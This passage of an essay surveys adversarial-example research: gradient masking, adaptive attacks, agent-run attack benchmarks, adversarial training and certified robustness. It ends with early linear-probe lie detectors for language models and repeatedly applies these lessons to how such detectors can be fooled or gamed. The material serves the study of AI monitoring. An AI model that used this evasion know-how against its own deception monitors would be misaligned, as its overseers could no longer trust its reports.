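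Popovic and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without the noise, and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255. Accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. They tested 16 versions, using two network designs, two values of ε and several ways of adding the noise. In all of them, the noisy network was more accurate than the noise-free one under the plain attack but less accurate under the averaged attack.

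The checklist probably failed to detect the noise because the noise makes the gradient less accurate but still useful. Repeated attacks still beat single-step attacks, and larger changes still make attacks more successful, but every attack is weaker than it should be. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that it may also miss some cases.

Researchers still cite the absence of warning signs as evidence that a defense does not mask gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which despite its title is about software that finds objects in photographs, says that its gradients are not masked, partly because attacks with full access beat transferred ones. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) takes similar results across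 several kinds of attack as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". It also tested an attack that combined a smooth substitute with averaging, which succeeded 31.5% of the time, more often than two attacks that used no gradients. But it limited that attack to 50 queries, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for 100 to 10,000 steps.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

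Testing practices improved after 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its designers had reported. They told the designers in advance, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

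Tramèr and colleagues picked each of the thirteen defenses to illustrate a different idea, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not the failure rate of defenses in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported on every defense on it. They also used only techniques that other researchers had already published, so the designers could have found the same weaknesses.

Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own defense. Others had designed a reasonable attack but not run it for long enough. One example is k-winners-take-all, a defense that deliberately destroys the gradient. At each layer it keeps only the largest values (the top 10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can change which values are kept, so the loss jumps between flat stretches. The designers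 ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and didn't restart them from different points, although restarts can often lower accuracy by another ten points or more.

The designers also tested the defense with altered images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest test that avoids gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that images transferred this way usually fool the network less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The designers had reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with the defense and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes and used it to reduce these figures to 0% and 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

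They concluded that when gradients are masked, attacks that use only a model's scores or labels can match or outperform those that follow the gradient. Reinforcement learning also needs only a score for each answer, so a useless gradient would not make a lie detector any safer if a developer used its verdict as a reward.

Another defense masked its gradients by accident. Its last step took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the step was enough to break the defense.

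### The wrong objective

Other designers ran their attacks properly but gave them the wrong goal. If the loss an attack maximizes does not track success, even a perfect search may fail. The clearest case that Tramèr and colleagues describe is a detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, which compares a classifier's scores for an image with its scores after adding random noise. For each label i other than the chosen label y, it computes a quantity that Tramèr and colleagues split into two parts:

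(average lead of i over y with noise) + (lead of y over i without noise)

The detector flags the image if the total of two scores is too high for any label. The first score is high if noise easily changes the classifier's answer, and the second is high if the classifier is unusually confident.

Standard attacks make one part or the other abnormal. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the answer. Projected gradient descent tries to maximize the loss, which makes the classifier far too confident. The detector's designers tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, which fixed the sensitivity to noise but not the excess confidence. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of the altered images.

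Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for normal scores. They searched for a small change to the input that would make the classifier's scores match those of an unaltered image with a different label. The detector caught 17% of the results, and a version of it that used ten kinds of noise and more computation caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it always fooled the classifier and the detector caught nothing, which is below the detector's false positive rate on ordinary images.

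This detector had learned to recognize the side effects of particular attacks. Similarly, a lie detector trained on lies from one kind of prompt may pick up features of the prompt. It could then score well on other lies of that kind without being able to recognize lying in general.

Complexity also made defenses look strong. One defense combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and standard attacks failed against it. On MNIST, they could not bring accuracy to zero even when they could change each pixel by 0.5, enough to turn any digit into a uniform gray square. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random changes, which brought accuracy below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image. This worked because the classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same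 image until the classifier got it wrong. Using more random samples would fix this but make the classifier slower.

Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the tests had not established that these defenses worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single attack worked on all thirteen defenses. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

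### One character

Two years later, in his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field kept publishing defenses that undergraduates then broke. But he thought researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly when they tried hard.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed how badly an evaluation could still go wrong. His example was a defense published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which he called the top conference in computer security. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a subset of them, accuracy rose to 100%, though an attack should lower it.

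An attack that does nothing would have left accuracy at 92%, so one that raises accuracy must be moving the images in the wrong direction. Carlini changed a single character in the code so that the attack minimized the loss instead of maximizing it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

He did not name the defense, but the details match Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, which filters and reconstructs images to remove adversarial changes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes its failure more fully. The original results showed clear signs of gradient masking, caused by a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The designers then changed the defense and added a component that their paper had not described, but the new version had a second bug, which another one-line change exposed.

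Carlini presented the case as an anecdote, and one bad paper is weak evidence of how common such errors are. But the case shows that peer reviewers at a leading conference could miss a warning sign as obvious as an attack that improves accuracy.

The problem has also appeared outside image classification. Model inversion attacks reconstruct private training images, such as faces, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defenses against these attacks changed the gradients the attacks rely on, but their designers kept testing them with fixed attacks. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more private information. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes research on image defenses as a "persistent cycle" of proposed defenses that adaptive attacks then break.

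### Attacks by AI agents

Because breaking a defense takes expert time, many published defenses may never have faced a serious attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break them. They searched 612,495 papers for defenses against adversarial images and narrowed them to 211 that were clearly distinct and had public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course.

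The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limits, such as ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value. Giving the agent the paper describing the defense did not help, and sometimes made it do worse.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defenses in the first version of the benchmark, it got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and computed gradients through 22. A single fast gradient sign step worked on 13, and a repeated attack worked on 11. In some of the failures, the agent could follow the gradient, but this did not produce a misclassified image. It never found a fix for these masked gradients, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had solved by hand seven years earlier.

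Later models did better. In the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Success on the simplified exercises was a poor guide to success on real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the simplified defenses, at 75% against 79%, but broke only 13% of the real ones.

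The 63% of defenses that survived were not necessarily robust. In the first version of the benchmark, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A successful attack does not prove that a defense is weak either, since some implementations were simplified or had poorly chosen settings. Models could also have seen published breaks of some defenses in training, but giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

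Even these scores weaken the view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The newest results are for language models instead of images. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper argues that every new defense should face at least this kind of automated attack. The first *AutoAdvExBench* agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so designers of lie detectors could afford to run such agents before publishing. However, an agent that finds no weakness may have failed for the same reasons as the human testers of 2018 and 2020.

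## 2017 to 2026: adversarial training, certified robustness and their limits

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken in 2018 both used adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea its standard form. They wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a single formula:

min_θ E[ max_δ loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε

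The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change δ that makes the classifier most wrong about image x. The minimum outside is the developer's problem: find parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low, averaged over all images (E stands for the average). Training works on both problems in turn, one batch of images at a time:

1. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
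2. Attack it from there with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255, with ε = 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images and adjust the parameters to lower it.

The worst change to an image shifts whenever the parameters do, so the third step might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

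The weighted sum w · x from the earlier examples shows what kind of classifier adversarial training produces. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one set of weights puts a photograph of a dog 1.0 above the threshold for "dog", and its absolute weights add up to 30.72. Another set puts the photograph only 0.8 above, but its absolute weights add up to 10. Ordinary training favors the first set because its margin is larger. With ε = 8/255, an attack reduces the first margin by 0.96, to 0.04, and the second by 0.31, to 0.49. Adversarial training therefore favors the second set. The resulting classifier ignores many faint clues that help on ordinary images, because an attacker can push them all in the same direction at once.

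### Why it held up

If projected gradient descent often found only weak attacks, the classifier would learn to resist only weak attacks. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks produced many different altered images, far apart from one another, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They had tested only a few images and had no proof, but later attacks have supported the conjecture.

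Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.3% accurate on ordinary photographs and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.3, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. They published both networks and invited other researchers to break them. Years later, the best attack on record still leaves the CIFAR-10 classifier 44.0% accurate, less than two points below the original claim.

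The claim held partly because it was modest: an attacker could still fool the classifier on more than half of all photographs.

The finished classifier is an ordinary network with nothing added in front of it, so its gradients still point towards inputs it gets wrong, and a standard attack gives a fair measure of its robustness.

Two of their other results show that adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. Networks trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method at large ε learned to recognize that attack's narrow range of changes, but projected gradient descent still defeated them. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. Adversarial training for a lie detector would need an attack that reliably finds the lies the detector misses, and a detector with more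 capacity than ordinary training requires.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

By 2020 designers were testing with projected gradient descent, but many ran it badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size, its usual loss and the habit of relying on one kind of attack. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row and needs no tuning:

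- projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself
- the same attack with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label
- a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image

The self-adjusting version starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

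The new loss addresses the trick that had made defensive distillation look strong. If z_y is the logit of the correct label and the other logits are in descending order, the loss for a correctly classified image is

−(z_y − second-highest logit) / (z_y − third-highest logit)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, this is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5 but makes the usual loss's gradient too small for the computer to store.

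Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but two classifiers, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defenses based on AutoAttack. It excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimization problem for each image, because such defenses usually hinder standard attacks without adding much robustness. The ranking therefore covers defenses whose robustness a standard attack can measure. For each defense, it also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including attacks that outsiders designed for that defense.

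That second figure has proved necessary because AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. On RobustBench, AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all, the defense that destroys its own gradient, with 18.5% accuracy, and an adapted attack reduced this to 7.4%. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when it was tested on images altered to fool the network it was built on.

### The record on CIFAR-10

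The table shows the best result by year of publication, using the lowest accuracy that RobustBench lists for each classifier at ε = 8/255. It omits 2022 because no classifier set a new record that year.

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | None |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | Yes |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | Yes |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | Yes |
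| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the first two years and by about 8 in the next four. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalled that he had been fairly optimistic because extending the trend up to 2020 in a straight line gave about 90% by 2024. Progress levelled off instead, although researchers had by then written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples.

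The 2024 record still stood in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July that the newest classifier in the ranking dated from 2024. Two years without a new entry may reflect lost interest in the benchmark as well as a lack of new ideas.

*MeanSparse* (2024) seems to beat the record, but an attack adapted to it removes the gain. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained classifier that blocks small variations around a feature's average value before each activation function. The modified classifier has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel cites in calling it the most robust classifier. But blocking small variations creates flat stretches, like the steps of the staircase classifier, and attackers already have a way around those. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71%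 of the same classifier without the operation.

Two more MeanSparse classifiers also ended up below their base classifiers. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, against 71.07% for its base. The other, tested on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, fell from 44.78% to 42.25% on RobustBench, against 42.66% for its base. These comparisons are slightly unfair because nobody had to adapt an attack to the plain classifiers, but they give no sign that the added operation helps.

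### Would more computing power solve it?

The holders of the 2024 record asked whether size alone could close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

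L is a mixture of ordinary and worst-case loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they get. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of compute on more images, was about one percentage point more robust. Training with more compute then produced the record of 73.71%.

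The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 25,000 leading AI chips 3,000 years. Their record classifier took a little over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion times fewer. Such a long extrapolation from small networks is uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods, so a better algorithm could change it.

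Part of the remaining error came from invalid test images, meaning altered images that no longer clearly showed the object named in their label. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the record classifier and judged 727 of them invalid. Some of the invalid images had become a blur, while 39% showed a wrong object so clearly that most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. If people classified all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

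The panel was small, with three judges from the research team, but the finding corrects the usual picture of adversarial examples. When a classifier is easy to fool, an altered panda still looks like a panda. Attacks on a robust classifier sometimes have to change what the image shows, and then it is unclear whether the classifier made a mistake.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per training step as standard training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust classifiers also need larger networks and more training images.

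The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is easy to overlook because papers on robust classifiers rarely report the accuracy of an undefended one. Bunzel compared 186 classifiers from RobustBench with undefended ones. The figures below are averages at the usual perturbation limits, 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy of robust classifiers | Gap to similar undefended networks | Gap to the best undefended network |
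|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The middle column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training hurts performance, since the last column also reflects better network designs. Its figures for the CIFAR datasets are approximate because Bunzel often had to use a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

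The best defended classifiers lose less accuracy. The record holder on CIFAR-10 is 93.7% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network, so it still makes about twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. A company whose system rarely faces attackers might reasonably decide against using such a defense. If making a lie detector harder to evade caused a similar loss of accuracy, the detector could flag many more honest statements.

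### Guarantees from random noise

Robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true figure. Certified robustness provides a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. For one small verified network on RobustBench, a proof guarantees 32.24% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between them. But the network is only 44.7% accurate on ordinary photographs.

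Proofs of this kind follow the possible effects of a change through the network layer by layer, and in 2019 none of them worked for networks large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by using only the network's outputs. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, with the same standard deviation σ for every input, then classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They trained the underlying network on noisy images so that it could classify them accurately.

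Suppose the network gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common label. The Euclidean length is the measure of distortion that Carlini and Wagner used. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16. For p = 0.9 the radius is only 0.64.

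The proof is based on the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p, the one most affected by a given change has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary brings it d/σ standard deviations closer, so the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and d = 1, this is Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so the top label is still the most likely. The guarantee holds until d reaches about 1.16, where the probability falls to 50%.

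The proof covers the worst possible classifier, so it needs no assumptions about the network's design. Even an attacker who knows everything about the network cannot change the prediction within the radius. Gradient masking can't produce a false certificate, since the method uses no gradients.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate needed far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds.

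On ImageNet, their classifiers got 49% of photographs right with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37% with a radius of at least 1, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Ordinary accuracy was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others had raised the score at radius 0.5 from 49% to 71% by removing the noise with an image generator before classifying.

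### How little the guarantee covers

A radius of 0.5 covers only very small changes when they are spread across a whole image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount a, the Euclidean length of the change is a · √150,528, or about 388a. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a = 0.5/388, or about 0.0013. The usual attack on ImageNet can change each value by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, which is 12 times as much. The smallest step that an 8-bit image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of one step in every value.

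Certifying robustness to the usual attack would take a radius of about 6.1. If the classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies of an image (p = 0.99), that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of σ = 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had already lost much of its accuracy at σ = 1.

Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof based only on the same noise and the same probabilities can certify changes longer than R, because for any such change, some classifier with those probabilities would switch its label. In 2020, Kumar, Levine and others proved a similar limit for other kinds of noise. For a broad class of distributions that treat each input independently, the certifiable change per input shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d at a given noise level, where d is the number of inputs.

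Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, so higher resolution is less harmful than this suggests. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger version can therefore tolerate four times the noise and have four times the radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the guarantee per input is unchanged.

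The guarantee also doesn't cover other kinds of change. A sticker that covers 1% of the photograph and changes each input there by 0.5 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 19, nearly 40 times the certified radius, yet a person could still easily recognize what the photograph shows. A certificate shows only that a label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong, so researchers count only the photographs that are both certified and correctly classified.

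A linear probe's robustness can be certified exactly with a simple formula. A two-class probe changes its classification of an activation vector h only if h moves a Euclidean distance of at least |w · h + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the weight vector, ‖w‖ is its Euclidean length and b is the bias. For a lie detector, though, neither a user's prompt nor further training of the model comes with a limit on how far it can move the activations.

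### What a strong detector would imply

Detecting altered images looks easier than classifying them, because a detector may simply refuse to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is small. He calls a detector robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

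1. Run the detector on the image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a panda by at most ε/2. The search in the second step will succeed, because the original image lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the altered one, and so within ε of the original. Since the detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the image, the image's label must be "panda".

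Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111.

The classifier built from the detector is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 inputs can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to use extra computation at inference time to gain robustness. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and evidence at the time suggested that a lack of data was what limited robustness. If extra computation could substitute for data, a strong detector would be less surprising.

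The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 is therefore as remarkable as a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. Without extra data, the best classifiers of 2021 were about 79% robust at 4/255.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. To convert their results into robust accuracy, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This can understate robust accuracy, since one image can count toward more than one of these rates. The results for 12 of the 14 still implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Those for feature squeezing, which He and colleagues had already broken, implied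 67% on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 54%. The robustness claimed for an MNIST detector covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another kind, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another.

Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks. Others had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector works, because the comparison can expose only claims that are too good, not modest claims that are wrong. *The Odds are Odd*, one of the two detectors that passed, did so with 66% against 79% for the best classifier, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

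Certified results are guarantees, so they don't overstate robustness, and they fit the theory closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at up to 8/255.

The theorem does not apply directly to most claims about lie detectors. It requires a measure of distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality, which even some common measures for stickers on images do not. It also covers only a fixed model, not one that changes during training. But it does apply if a probe is easy to fool with small changes to the activations and a developer adds a second detector to reject activations that look tampered with. If the pair were robust at some distance, the developer could in principle build a lie classifier that is robust at half that distance without rejecting anything. To make the pair robust, the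 developer would therefore have to solve most of the problem that made the probe easy to fool.

Tramèr also excluded detectors whose designers reported only an AUROC, because AUROC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. Many papers on lie detectors use AUROC as their headline metric.

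## 2022 to early 2025: the first lie detectors for language models

The first researchers wanted to know whether they could tell from a model's activations which statements are true. If so, a detector could compare the model's words with its activations and flag mismatches. Most detectors from these years were probes, which used the model's activations, but one kind asked the model further questions instead.

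### How to build a probe

A typical linear probe for lies takes five steps:

1. Collect honest and deceptive texts that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations h at one layer for each token.
3. Find a direction w and an offset b that make w · h + b high for deceptive text and low for honest text.
4. To score a new reply, compute w · h + b for each of its tokens and take the average.
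5. Score a large number of ordinary chat replies, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

The simplest way to do the third step is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, which average (1, 2) on honest text and (3, 3) on deceptive text. Then w = (2, 1), and setting b = −6.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages.

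Suppose the three tokens of a reply have activations (1, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 3). Their scores are −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, so the reply scores 1.5, which is on the deceptive side of the halfway point. If 1% of ordinary replies score above 2, the threshold is 2 and the probe does not flag the reply. If ordinary replies scored lower and the threshold were 1, the probe would flag it.

The example also shows how a probe can respond to role-play as well as lying. Suppose the first number rises when the model lies and the second rises when the prompt calls for role-play. If all the deceptive training texts come from role-play, both numbers differ between the two sets and w gives weight to both. An honest reply to a role-play prompt, with average activations of (1, 6), then also scores 1.5.

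Most researchers fit w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them to bring σ(w · h + b) as close as possible to 1 for deceptive text and 0 for honest text.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to check statements that people can't check themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the word itself should no longer tell them apart. Finally, it fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing

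(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second penalizes giving both 0.5, which would make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten collections of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues therefore counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which made 50% the lowest possible score.

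Burns and colleagues came closest to testing lie detection when they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the models were robust to the misleading prefix. A prefix of correct answers also had a similar effect, they noticed, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers. They did not test the method on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

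### Probes trained on true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, each labeled true or false, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They recorded a model's activations at the end of each statement, then trained a small neural network to classify the statements from those activations, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7b. When OPT-6.7b was given a few worked examples and asked whether statements were true, its accuracy was about 54%.

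The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, reaching at most 64%. It labeled too many of them true. After Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested for false statements, not lies, because nobody had given the model a reason to contradict what it believed.

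### "Still no lie detector"

Within months, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. It was 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

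Contrast-consistent search scored 50% to 57% on pairs of statements and their negations, where the lowest possible score is 50%. At two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned to recognize negation. It gave statements without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and statements with "not" an average of at most 0.04. These values satisfy both terms of the loss almost perfectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that better training data might fix the problem with "not", but their deeper objection applied to any such data. To label statements reliably, researchers must choose ones whose truth is beyond dispute and which the model is likely to know. Among those statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and many other properties. A probe that learned one of these instead of truth would pass the tests but fail on the disputed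 or obscure statements for which people would want a detector.

Doing without labels does not avoid this. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related point: contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent one need not be the model's knowledge.

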